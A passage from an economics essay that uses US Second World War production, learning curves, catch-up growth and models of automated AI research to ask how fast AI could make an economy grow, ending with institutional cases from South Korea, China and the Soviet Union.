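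The other large war economies are worse tests of a growth ceiling because they were bombed or invaded. West German output, for instance, grew by only 3.7 per cent a year between 1938 and 1944. At its peak, the United States made considerably more munitions than Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union combined, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison, cited in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

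### Where the extra output came from

The United States economy had a great deal of slack in early 1939, but by one estimate it was gone before the country entered the war. *The End of the Great Depression 1939–41* (Gordon and Krenn, 2010; revised 2014) estimates that in early 1939 output was 22 per cent below what the economy could produce under normal peacetime conditions, and that just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 it was 1 per cent above that level.

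An economy can evidently run into bottlenecks while many of its workers are idle. Unemployment averaged 9.9 per cent in 1941, but several key industries were already producing all they could. Car makers could not get enough steel to meet demand, and aircraft took so much aluminium that factories made fewer tea kettles and zips. Gordon and Krenn measured the effect with the fiscal multiplier, the rise in output for each extra dollar of government spending. In the 2010 version of their paper, the multiplier was 1.80 for the period up to mid-1941, but 0.88 when they included the rest of the year. A multiplier below one means that private spending falls as the government spends more.

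Output in 1944 was nonetheless 50% higher than in 1941. A wartime economy can exceed its normal capacity because people will work in ways they would not accept in peacetime.

Output grew at a continuous rate of 14.2 per cent a year, and extra work accounts for roughly 6 to 7 percentage points of that. Between 1940 and 1944, unemployment fell by 7.5 million and the armed forces grew by 10.9 million, while the civilian labour force stayed between 54 and 56 million. The number of people at work or in uniform therefore rose by somewhat more than a third, and more than half of the additional people came from outside the workforce. If labour's share of income was two thirds, the extra people account for about 5 percentage points of annual growth. Longer hours add 1 to 2 points, assuming that hours in the whole economy rose by half as much as in manufacturing.

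That leaves 7 or 8 points a year for idle plant coming back into use, new plant and higher productivity, whose contributions are hard to separate. Steel companies had been running well below capacity in 1940, and many factories added night shifts, so some of the growth came from using existing equipment more. The government paid for two thirds of investment in manufacturing plant between mid-1940 and mid-1945. *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs, 2004) puts net government investment for 1942–45 at $99.4 billion and net private investment slightly below zero. Higgs argues that most of this government investment had little value beyond helping to win the war.

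Productivity is the most puzzling part. Aircraft plants and shipyards became much more efficient as they gained experience, but they had started from a low level. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) points out that labour and capital in manufacturing rose substantially along with output, and concludes that the war lowered manufacturing productivity. Marginal Revolution's *Was World War II good for the American economy?* (2011) quotes the economic historian Alexander Field, who thinks that employment and productivity would both probably have been higher in 1942 without the war. If these accounts are right, a residual of 7 or 8 points a year looks too large, possibly because real GDP overstates how much the economy produced.

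### What a tank was worth

Statisticians add tanks to shoes by multiplying the quantity of each by its price. This works in a market because prices roughly reflect what buyers will pay and what one more unit costs to make. Higgs objects that wartime prices reflected neither. The government fixed prices, rationed many goods and banned others, and it reimbursed many weapons makers for whatever they spent. Many of the weapons had not existed before the war, so they had no prewar price for comparison.

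He also questioned whether weapons belong in GDP at all. GDP counts final goods, but defence is arguably an overhead that a society pays to enjoy other things. The table compares five series from his paper. Simon Kuznets, who did much to invent national income accounting, produced the middle two.

| Measure of real output (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1944 | 1946 | Annual growth, 1939–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
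| Commerce Department, 1990 edition | 127 | 193 | 153 | 14.0% |
| Commerce Department, 1975 edition | 126 | 173 | 149 | 11.5% |
| Kuznets, correcting for overpriced weapons and leaving out soldiers' pay | 122 | 136 | 151 | 6.3% |
| Kuznets, counting only military equipment and buildings | 122 | 122 | 147 | 4.1% |
| Higgs, leaving out all military spending | 119 | 105 | 145 | 1.1% |

Kuznets defended counting war output. He argued that in a "life and death struggle", winning is as important a purpose of the economy as people's welfare, though only for as long as the emergency lasts. Higgs replied that defending a society is a form of maintenance, even in an emergency. Other economists had argued that GDP can measure production even when it is a poor guide to well-being. Higgs rejected that too, because without meaningful prices there is no way to add up the products. The historian Harold Vatter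 told him that the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944, so consumption per civilian was higher than the per-person figures suggest. Higgs accepted the arithmetic, but found it unsettling to count civilians as better off because the army had taken millions of other consumers away.

Higgs is convincing on living standards. But a growth ceiling concerns how much an economy can make, so it can't be judged by a measure that gives no weight to 297,000 aircraft and 86,000 tanks. Higgs himself called the physical quantities awesome. War production did surge, but the pricing problem makes the exact growth rate uncertain. Kuznets thought that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable civilian industries before the war. After he adjusted for this, war production still rose by 68 per cent between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and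 Rockoff compare that with rises of 78 per cent in the government's munitions index and 56 per cent in a third estimate.

The five series differ greatly for 1944 but little for 1946, when the economy was again making mostly civilian goods. They show 1946 output 45 to 53 per cent above its 1939 level, while the BEA's current figures show it 68 per cent above. Growth over the seven years was therefore between 5 and 8 per cent a year. That is a safer measure of what the economy gained than 18 per cent. It is still remarkably fast for a frontier economy, although it includes the recovery from the Depression.

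### Converting factories and rationing metal

Trucks were the easiest to switch to military use, because the army could buy them straight from existing production lines. Most weapons needed new factories or a complete refit of old ones. Aircraft makers had been building planes almost by hand, to detailed specifications from each buyer. Ilzetzki describes how the armed forces agreed to buy standard models so that makers could use production lines, then modified the planes at their own centres. Makers also gave more of the work to subcontractors.

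The government began to limit civilian production in June 1941 and later stopped the production of new cars. Roosevelt set up the War Production Board in January 1942 to run the industrial effort, and the board had a small planning committee to anticipate problems. In March 1942 the committee advised against building new plants where existing ones were adequate. It recommended giving contracts to factories that were making inessential civilian goods and having them use the simple machine tools they already had, even if that cost more.

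Metal was harder to manage. At first, officials gave each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill orders with higher ratings first. But no official wanted the blame for a late delivery, so almost every contract got the top rating, A-1, and the government had to invent ratings above it. An A-1 rating came to mean that a manufacturer could look for materials, with no guarantee of getting them. Ratings determined which orders came first but didn't limit total orders to what the supply could cover. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone" (quoted in HistoryNet).

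The Controlled Materials Plan, which became compulsory in July 1943, rationed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium instead. The army, the navy and other claimants told the War Production Board how much they needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each claimant a monthly allotment. Claimants divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed ration numbers on to their own suppliers until the numbers reached the mills. For one quarter, claimants requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 per cent more than the expected supply, and the board allotted 16.9 million.

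Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that this plan came too late to explain the surge in weapons production that many historians have credited to it. By July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Contractors did not use all the metal the board had allotted, which suggests that shortages had eased before the plan took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the earlier delays were largely due to the time it takes to build factories, and that firms chasing contracts did much of the coordination themselves, as prospectors did in the gold rush of 1849. Their monthly data are strong evidence that the plan did not cause the surge. They are weaker evidence that markets did, because by July 1943 the government had been paying for factories and restricting civilian goods for well over a year.

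### A ceiling on aircraft and a ceiling on everything

In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. That same month, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the army's chief of staff approved a plan for a force of only 2,726 combat planes. Ilzetzki recounts that Kuznets and his former student Robert Nathan, who had run the government's national income statistics, estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build 50,000. Factories built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

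Nathan did better when he considered the economy as a whole. In 1940 he led a study of what the country could produce at full employment. It concluded that the military could take at most 40 to 45 per cent of output, because the people doing the work still needed food, clothing, housing and transport. In *Oral History Interview with Robert R. Nathan* (Johnson, 1989), he recalled that the study also found that full mobilisation would need ten million more tons of steel. Steel companies thought this was crazy, since they had been using only a fifth of their capacity a few years earlier. They agreed to expand after the government threatened to build the mills itself and then offered generous terms. The upper estimate of 45 per cent proved about right, as government purchases peaked at 44 per cent of GDP and defence work at 40 per cent of the labour force.

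In January 1942, Roosevelt announced targets of 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks for that year, and 125,000 planes and 75,000 tanks for 1943. The armed forces then added their own requirements. Nathan chaired the War Production Board's planning committee and Kuznets was its chief economist. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record how far the plans exceeded Nathan and Kuznets's estimates by March. The last row of the table gives the board's later figures for actual output, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

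| Billions of dollars | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Military plans, munitions and war construction | 62.6 | 110.1 |
| Of which munitions | 47.7 | 95.2 |
| Committee's estimate of what was feasible, munitions and war construction | 40 | 60 |
| Munitions actually produced | 31.6 | 56.4 |

The committee made its estimate by forecasting national income, working out how much of it the civilian economy could spare, and checking the result against supplies of labour and raw materials. Kuznets's own study found that the 1943 programme would run short of copper, zinc, nickel and rubber, and that some types of machine tool would take more than two years to supply in the numbers the 1942 plans required. He also found that the plans needed more workers than the country had.

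Setting the targets too high would have reduced output, because factories can't increase every component at the same rate. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel et al., 2013) gives the example of tanks without treads and planes without propellers. Shipyards already had this problem. By October 1941 they had received enough steel, by weight, for 55 more ships than they had finished by the following April. Some of the steel had come in the wrong sizes or the wrong order, and yards were also waiting for turbines, valves and welding rods.

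General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply, was furious. He called the data unreliable and asked the board to keep Kuznets's report "from the eyes of thoughtful men". The dispute came to a head in the autumn of 1942. Roosevelt's administration sided with the economists, and the armed forces eventually accepted lower goals. According to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a Hoover Institution review of a book about the dispute, the lower goals also meant postponing the invasion of western Europe from 1943 to at least 1944.

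Munitions output was two thirds of the original plan in 1942 and about three fifths in 1943. Munitions and war construction together were probably somewhat above the committee's estimates, as the committee had said was possible. The comparison is rough, because the estimates use 1941 prices and the output figures mostly use 1943 prices. The committee's forecast of national income was also good. If it was in constant prices, it implied growth of 14 to 19 per cent in 1943, and real GDP grew by 17 per cent.

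The economists' estimates of total production were close in both 1940 and 1942, but they were far too pessimistic about aircraft in 1940 and too optimistic in 1942, so they had not simply become more cautious or more skilled. In the same month that they called the overall plans impossible, they thought factories could build 105,000 to 110,000 aircraft in 1943. Output was only about 100,000 even in 1944.

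The output of a single product is hard to forecast because it can grow at the expense of others. Even at its peak, aircraft procurement equaled only a tenth of pre-war GDP, so the industry could multiply many times over by taking metal, machinery and workers from elsewhere. Its methods were also changing quickly, and the number of planes depended on the type, since a training aircraft needs far less material than a heavy bomber. A whole economy can draw on outside resources only through imports. Otherwise, it has to use its idle people and plant, bring in new workers, lengthen hours or become more productive, and in 1942 Nathan and Kuznets could count most of those reserves.

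Two other differences made the estimate of the total easier to get right. It extended less than two years ahead, whereas the 1940 aircraft estimate was for a programme that would last for years. It also became partly self-fulfilling once the armed forces cut their plans to fit it. No one knows whether the original targets would have produced the chaos Kuznets predicted or a little more output than the country achieved.

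The growth of aircraft production suggests that the output of robots or computer chips might also grow quickly, and it is a good reason to distrust any ceiling calculated from an industry's present capacity. It doesn't show that the whole economy could grow at a similar pace. But the limit on total output depended heavily on the number of workers, so machines that could do their work would raise it.

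### Why growth stopped

Growth fell to 7.9 per cent in 1944, and output shrank slightly in 1945. By then the country had used nearly all its reserves of labour. Unemployment was just over 1 per cent, and the share of the labour force in defence work had levelled off at about 40 per cent. The armed forces also wanted many of the same people as the factories. The military planned to expand from four million people in 1942 to as many as twelve million by the end of 1944, according to a wartime pamphlet by the economist Harold Metz that Time covered in *Manpower Two Bits Worth*. Metz asked how the country could do that and also supply its allies while people worked an average of 42 hours a week.

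Weapons production also levelled off because the armed forces had ordered enough. Total munitions output peaked in late 1943. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. All three then fell because orders fell, although the mills could have made more. Aircraft output kept rising until March 1944 because combat losses were high and new models were replacing old ones. Ammunition output did not peak until January 1945, after the Germans had fought on longer than planners expected.

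So output in 1944 doesn't show the most the United States could have produced. After it ran out of workers, it could have kept expanding by adding machines, but only if there had been demand for what the factories made. The government wanted weapons, and by late 1943 it could see that it would soon have enough to win the war.

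## How fast producers and countries learn

During the Second World War, American aircraft plants came to produce about three and a half times as many planes as in January 1942, with about two and a half times as much labour and floor space. Learning of this kind contributed to every growth spurt, and because it takes time, it could itself set a ceiling on growth.

Producers can copy methods that others already use, get better through practice, or discover new methods. A frontier economy has little to copy from abroad, so for AI to keep raising its productivity, most of the new methods will have to come from practice and discovery.

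### Why later starters grew faster

Countries that industrialised later usually took less time to double their income. The table combines figures from *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels* (Parente and Prescott, 2004) with a comparison of 50 countries from *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution* (Lucas, 2007). The dollar figures are income per person at 1990 prices.

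| Economy | Starting point | Years to double income per person | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1750 | nearly 100 | 0.7% |
| Britain and the Netherlands | on reaching $2,000 | over 50 | under 1.4% |
| Leading economies | since 1900 | about 35 | 2.0% |
| Countries that reached $2,000 after 1950 | on reaching $2,000 | 10 to 20 | 3.5 to 7.2% |
| Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | after 1950 | 10 or fewer | 7.2% or more |

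The 50-country comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat because it includes only countries that had reached $4,000 by 1990. A country that reached $2,000 in 1975, for example, appears only if it doubled its income within 15 years. But the contrast between England and Japan doesn't depend on that selection.

Lucas explained the pattern with a simple rule. The leader's income per person grows at 2 per cent a year, and a follower's grows faster the further behind it is:

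follower's growth = 2% × (leader's income ÷ follower's income)^(2/3)

He chose the exponent to fit western Europe between 1960 and 2000, though any value from 0.5 to 0.83 fitted about as well. The same curve fitted Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

| Follower's income as a share of the leader's | Growth implied by the rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 4.5% |
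| 50% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 2.0% |

A country that starts at a tenth of the leader's income would average 5.9 per cent growth a year over the first 30 years and 3.6 per cent over the next 30. Its growth slows because it has less left to copy as it catches up. The rule also explains why countries that start later grow faster. In 1960, when Lucas put the leader's income at $12,000, a country at $2,000 would have doubled its income in about 12 years. In 1900, when the leader's income was about $3,600 by the same rule, that doubling would have taken 25 years.

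The rule describes what a country could achieve, and many achieved less. Lucas fitted it only to economies that were fairly open to trade, and even among these, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Thailand grew more slowly than it implies. Taken literally, the rule implies that the poorest countries grow fastest, and Lucas asked who in a poor and largely illiterate farming society could absorb so much new technology. Parente and Prescott put more weight on policies that stop firms from adopting better methods. Latin America stayed at roughly a quarter of the leader's income for a century, although it had access to the same knowledge as Japan.

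AI might supply some of the expertise that poor countries lack, and if it moved the frontier faster, they would have more to copy. Faster catch-up could raise world growth considerably, but it would not raise growth in the leading country, which is set at 2 per cent by assumption in the rule.

Even in a frontier economy, average firms can still copy the best ones, which are well ahead of them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies advanced AI, suggests that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers better. The estimate multiplies a twofold gain from bringing workers closer to the level of the best workers, a threefold gain from bringing firms closer to the level of the best firms, and a twofold gain from moving office workers into manual jobs.

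The estimate of a tenfold gain looks generous. Some firms lead because of a patent, a location or a well-known brand, which others can't copy. Extra manual workers would also need tools and workplaces. Even if the tenfold gain were available, it would be a one-time increase and wouldn't permanently raise the growth rate.

### What practice can add

Copying a method is only the beginning, because people then get better at using it. Lucas (1993), in *Making a Miracle*, looked to learning on the job for an explanation of very rapid income growth. The usual way to describe this learning is a formula that Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft:

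labour for the *n*th unit = labour for the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

The exponent *b* sets the speed of learning. If labour per unit falls by 20 per cent each time total past output doubles, *b* is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. If the first plane takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second then takes 800, the fourth 640, the eighth 512 and the sixteenth about 410.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as many units as the last. A plant that builds 100 planes a month needs one month to go from 100 planes to 200, but 16 months to go from 1,600 to 3,200. So at a steady rate of production, learning soon becomes very slow.

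It need not slow if production keeps growing. Suppose every industry had a learning curve like this one and kept making the same goods. In steady growth, total past output grows at the same rate as current output, so

output growth = input growth + 0.32 × output growth

which makes output growth about 1.5 times input growth. If labour and capital together grew by 10 per cent a year, output would grow by almost 15 per cent. If they stopped growing, growth from learning would gradually fade too. Practice can amplify a growth spurt, but something else has to keep expanding the inputs.

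The calculation assumes that practice causes the whole fall in costs, which is hard to establish. Lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales, so total past output grows faster whether or not anyone is learning. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a plant's own experience, such as better tools from other industries. In most data, past output rises so steadily that economists can't separate its effect from that of time.

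*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids this problem by studying American war production, because military needs made orders rise sharply and then fall. It uses 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, and cost data on more than 500 military products.

Ford began building an armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that the gains came from experience, because if they had depended on high output, the labour per car would have risen when output dropped.

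Across the full dataset, experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs, although experience mattered far more for some products than for others. If practice causes only half of a 20 per cent learning curve, output grows about 1.2 times as fast as inputs, instead of 1.5 times. An AI boom that raised production very quickly would speed up only the part of learning that depends on production.

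### How aircraft plants responded to larger orders

Ilzetzki's work on aircraft plants is the most careful study of whether large orders make a factory more productive. He used monthly reports that 61 plants sent to the Army Air Forces. The plants made 83 models on 204 production lines, counting each combination of plant and model as one line. Each month, plants reported how many hours of work had gone into the last plane they delivered, so he could measure productivity in aircraft and avoid the problem of wartime prices. He measured capital by floor space.

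The older learning-curve studies had a serious flaw. The plants that had built the most planes by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier, and the government had good reason to give orders to plants that could deliver. Much of what looked like learning may therefore have been the government giving more orders to plants that were already more productive.

Ilzetzki needed changes in orders that were unrelated to how good a plant was. He divided aircraft into six broad types, including bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted each line's orders from the output of the same type on all other lines. If the country needed more bombers, every bomber line got more work, including the mediocre ones. Military strategy drove these changes in demand. Britain needed fighters in 1940 and 1941, the bombing campaign raised demand for bombers in 1943, and demand for fighters surged again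 once commanders saw that bombers needed escorts.

In Ilzetzki's 2023 draft, each additional 1 per cent of demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a per cent within a year. So if orders doubled, productivity would rise by about 26 per cent, and the plant would still need nearly 60 per cent more labour and capital to fill them. Plants whose equipment was in heavy use at the start of the war improved 60 to 100 per cent more than plants with spare capacity. Ilzetzki also concludes in the published version (*American Economic Review*, 2024) that the gains were concentrated in plants short of capacity.

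He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can fill a large order by adding shifts. Adding shifts is expensive for a plant that already works long hours, so that plant has more to gain from changing its methods. The busiest plants were more likely to adopt production lines, subcontracted more of the work and did better at keeping absenteeism down. This helps explain how the industry exceeded the limits Nathan and Kuznets had estimated in 1940.

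Ilzetzki compared production lines with one another in the same months, so he can't show how much productivity would have risen if every plant's orders had grown equally. Subcontractors and good managers were scarce, and a plant that hired them left fewer for the others.

Extra machinery may also explain some of what looks like learning. Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design during the war, were for decades a favourite example of learning by practice. According to Lafond and colleagues, the economist Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' capital in 2001 and found that labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had more equipment, and that earlier studies had greatly overestimated the role of learning. Ilzetzki's estimates are less open to this objection because he allows for capital, but he counts a square foot of floor the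 same however good the machines on it are.

### Why manufacturing got less productive during the war

While aircraft plants were improving, American manufacturing as a whole seems to have become less productive. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, and by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. It had risen by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

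Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, explains how every product can get cheaper to make while productivity falls. In a hypothetical economy that makes only heavy bombers, factories get steadily better at building the B-24, then stop, install new machine tools and start on the B-29, which at first costs far more. Costs then fall again. The factories improve in almost every month, but they may be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning.

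A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, but it flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin. If it was worth three B-24s, costs hadn't really risen, but there was no market to establish their relative value.

Field blames the sudden change in products for much of the decline. Factories also suffered from shortages, so they hoarded materials and repeatedly stopped and restarted production. Most of what workers had learned was of little use after 1945, because the country stopped making the products they had learned to make.

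Field's wartime figures rest on doubtful prices, as he acknowledges, so the comparison of 1941 with 1948 is safer. That comparison counts government-owned factories as capital, including some built for weapons, but leaving out all government-owned factories would raise the figure only to about −0.5 per cent a year. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument, but the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that fast learning in a few war industries spread to manufacturing in general.

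Ilzetzki and Field can both be right, because Ilzetzki studied individual product models and Field studied a sector whose products kept changing. An AI boom would probably look more like Field's sector. An economy that switched quickly to making robots, power plants and data centres, and then to new designs of each, would repeatedly return to the early part of the learning curve, where production costs are high.

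AI could spread what it learns faster than a wartime workforce could. When one shipyard found a better method, the others didn't necessarily benefit, and studies disagree about how far such knowledge spread. If machines did the work, a firm could copy what one machine had learned to thousands of others overnight, although the first plant would still have to learn by making mistakes.

### Discovery when there is nobody to copy

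A frontier economy uses research to find methods it couldn't learn through imitation or practice, and research gets harder as it goes on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI. Researchers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, and later by better balancing model size and the amount of data. Each discovery can be made only once, so the next improvement takes more work.

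With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows down. But if AI did the research, better AI would enlarge the research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at building their successors. Chip design has long had a similar loop, in which better chips run better software for designing chips, but it hasn't led to explosive growth in the world economy.

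Whether the loop speeds up depends on its returns, meaning the number of times the machine workforce doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the workforce doubles more than once, returns are above one and each improvement comes sooner than the last. The table shows how long successive doublings of the workforce would take if the first took a year, machines did all the research and none of it duplicated other work.

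| Returns | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 months | 11.0 months | 10.5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Tadepalli's central estimate for AI software is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The range includes both a feedback loop that quickly fades and one that produces runaway progress. At the central estimate, progress would speed up so gradually that an outside observer might not notice for years.

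These returns concern efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Tadepalli argues that capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, must also improve fast enough. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher, and many copies of a weak model might not replace one either. In his model, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

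He estimated capability growth from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, which has been doubling every four to seven months. That seems fast enough, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. AI progress accelerated in 49 per cent of his simulations, even with no additional computers or human researchers. That figure mainly reflects uncertainty, since estimates of past efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten.

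### From better AI to a faster economy

Runaway progress in AI software would not by itself make the economy grow quickly. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research across several fields. They define growth as explosive when its rate keeps rising, rather than when it passes the 30 per cent threshold. In their model, two feedback loops counteract the growing difficulty of research. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

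According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

A simplified calculation shows how much the loops have to overcome. Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Forethought uses, imply that research effort must double about three times to double productivity across the economy. For computer chips, a fifth of one doubling is enough. The calculation assumes that machines do all the research, people still do most other work, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and capital receives a third of income. Each doubling of productivity then raises output, and therefore research spending, by about one and a half doublings once firms have added capital to match.

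But each time productivity in the wider economy doubles, research has to double three times to keep productivity growing at the same pace. The economic loop supplies only one and a half of those doublings, so growth would slow unless the technological loop supplied the rest. For that to happen, a dollar must buy about 2.8 times as much machine research each time productivity doubles.

That isn't obviously a high bar. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, whereas productivity in the wider economy takes decades to double. But past gains in chips and algorithms depended on rapidly growing research budgets and may slow without that growth. Cheaper chips also don't make every kind of research cheaper, because laboratories still need reagents, test rigs and people to run them.

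If the condition holds, AI would remove the limit that has kept frontier growth near 2 per cent, and premise 3 would fail for the leading economies as well as for those that copy them. If it doesn't, machines could still raise output by doing more work with existing methods, but research would add less and less.

### Research that has to wait for results

These calculations mostly leave out delays, and many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for tests. AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 6.6, so the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could only double the project's speed.

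A laboratory with plenty of AI could run more tests at once, but that helps only when the tests don't depend on each other's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that such limits might hold back an intelligence explosion. The usual models estimate whether an explosion would occur from how fast algorithms have improved relative to the research that went into them. But that research grew over many years, and a workforce that multiplied within months might have to wait for results far more often.

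The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the time each round of the loop takes also limits progress. If building and testing each new AI system takes six months, there can be only two rounds a year. Each round might bring a bigger improvement than the last, making progress faster than exponential, but progress would never become infinite on a particular date, as it does in some economic models. To exceed this limit, AI would have to shorten the rounds.

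Computing power is often the scarce resource in AI research, because researchers need it to train models and run experiments as well as to run automated researchers. Tadepalli leaves those other uses out of his model, so his estimate of 49 per cent for a fixed stock of computers is more likely to be too high than too low. In other fields, the equipment may not exist yet. Forethought expects some technologies to make little progress until robots have built the infrastructure for experiments, so the speed of discovery in those technologies depends on the speed of construction, however clever the researchers are.

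AI also has to be able to do the research. AI companies report that it already speeds up their work, though Tadepalli notes that each company measures the speedup differently.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on early evidence from two case studies. Agents already make progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but much of research is deciding what to try and judging whether the result means anything. Two cases are a very small sample, and models are improving so quickly that the conclusion may soon be out of date.

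## Institutions and political consent

Institutions here are the rules and organisations that decide who may build, who gets credit and land, and who bears the losses when an economy changes. Even a firm with workers, machines and a good design depends on them for permission to build, land and loans. The claim that bad institutions prevent growth spurts is different from the claim that even good institutions limit how fast a spurt can go. Only the second, if true, would put a ceiling on AI-driven growth in rich countries, where institutions already work fairly well.

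### Cheap credit and export targets in South Korea

In 1960 output per person was $883 in South Korea and $873 in Ghana, at 1985 prices. By 1989 it had risen to $6,206 in South Korea and fallen to $815 in Ghana (Rodrik 1995, *Getting interventions right*). South Korea's growth involved state intervention in markets. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) argues that South Korea and Taiwan deliberately got prices "wrong". Both nationalised their banks and distorted interest rates and exchange rates to encourage investment and exports.

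The economist Alice Amsden argued that these subsidies worked because the South Korean government required firms to meet export targets in return. A firm that kept missing its targets could lose its cheap loans. Exports were a good test because officials could count them easily and foreign customers had no reason to buy poor products as a favour.

Rodrik agrees that intervention mattered but doubts that export incentives started the boom. When exports took off in 1964–65, exporting was at most 10 per cent more profitable relative to other business than in the preceding couple of years, and less profitable than in 1959–60. Rodrik thinks the steep rise in investment drove growth, and also drove exports because the country had to pay for foreign machines.

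In his account, investment had been low because firms couldn't coordinate. Suppose a machinery maker would earn 15 per cent on a new plant if it could buy good local castings, but would lose money without them. A foundry would earn 15 per cent too, but only if it had a machinery maker to supply. Neither builds unless it expects the other to. A government can get both built by subsidising both plants or by having a state-owned firm build one. Once both are running, they are profitable without help.

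The best causal evidence comes from a later programme. From 1973 to 1979 the South Korean government promoted six heavy industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, mainly because it feared that American troops would leave and it had no arms industry of its own to face North Korea. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) reports that subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, at interest rates averaging five percentage points below the benchmark. It compares the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing before and after the programme began. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 per cent more, and their labour productivity was more than 15 per cent higher by the end. Some of the gains appeared only after the programme had stopped. Foreign lenders had not expected such gains. In 1969 the World Bank blocked a proposed steel mill because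 it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

Lane's results are good evidence that the government changed what South Korea made, but weaker evidence that it made the whole economy grow faster. A comparison between industries can't detect a gain or loss that all of them shared, and the economy had already been growing quickly for a decade before 1973.

### Markets alongside the plan in China

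China's reformers had to introduce markets without ruining the many firms that relied on cheap supplies from the state. *Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) explains how they did it. Suppose a mill has to deliver 100 tonnes of steel at a planned price of 600 yuan a tonne, when the market price would be 1,000. Abolishing the plan would cost the mill's customers 40,000 yuan. Under China's dual-track system, the mill would still have to deliver the 100 tonnes at the planned price but could sell anything extra at the market price. If each extra tonne costs 800 yuan to make, the mill gains 200 yuan on it, and the customers supplied under the plan lose nothing.

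As the economy grew, the planned quantities became a small part of it. But well-connected people could buy at the planned price and resell at the market price, and anger at this corruption contributed to the protests of 1989.

Local officials also had reasons to want growth. Chenggang Xu's *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011) describes a system in which the central leadership appoints local leaders but lets them run most of the economy. Provinces and cities tried new policies and competed for investment. Local governments could also turn farmland into industrial sites, and for decades they paid farmers compensation based on the value of the crops rather than the land's value for building.

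Economists and political scientists disagree about whether growth advanced officials' careers. Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their provinces grew faster. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found no evidence that growth raised officials' rank in the Communist Party, where ties to top leaders mattered more. Officials may have pursued growth anyway, because it brought their governments more revenue.

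### Heavy investment with little growth

The Soviet Union invested heavily for decades, but *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that its growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. Easterly and Fischer trace the slowdown to unusually steep diminishing returns, because Soviet machines were poor substitutes for workers. Central planning may explain this, since managers had little incentive to use new equipment well.

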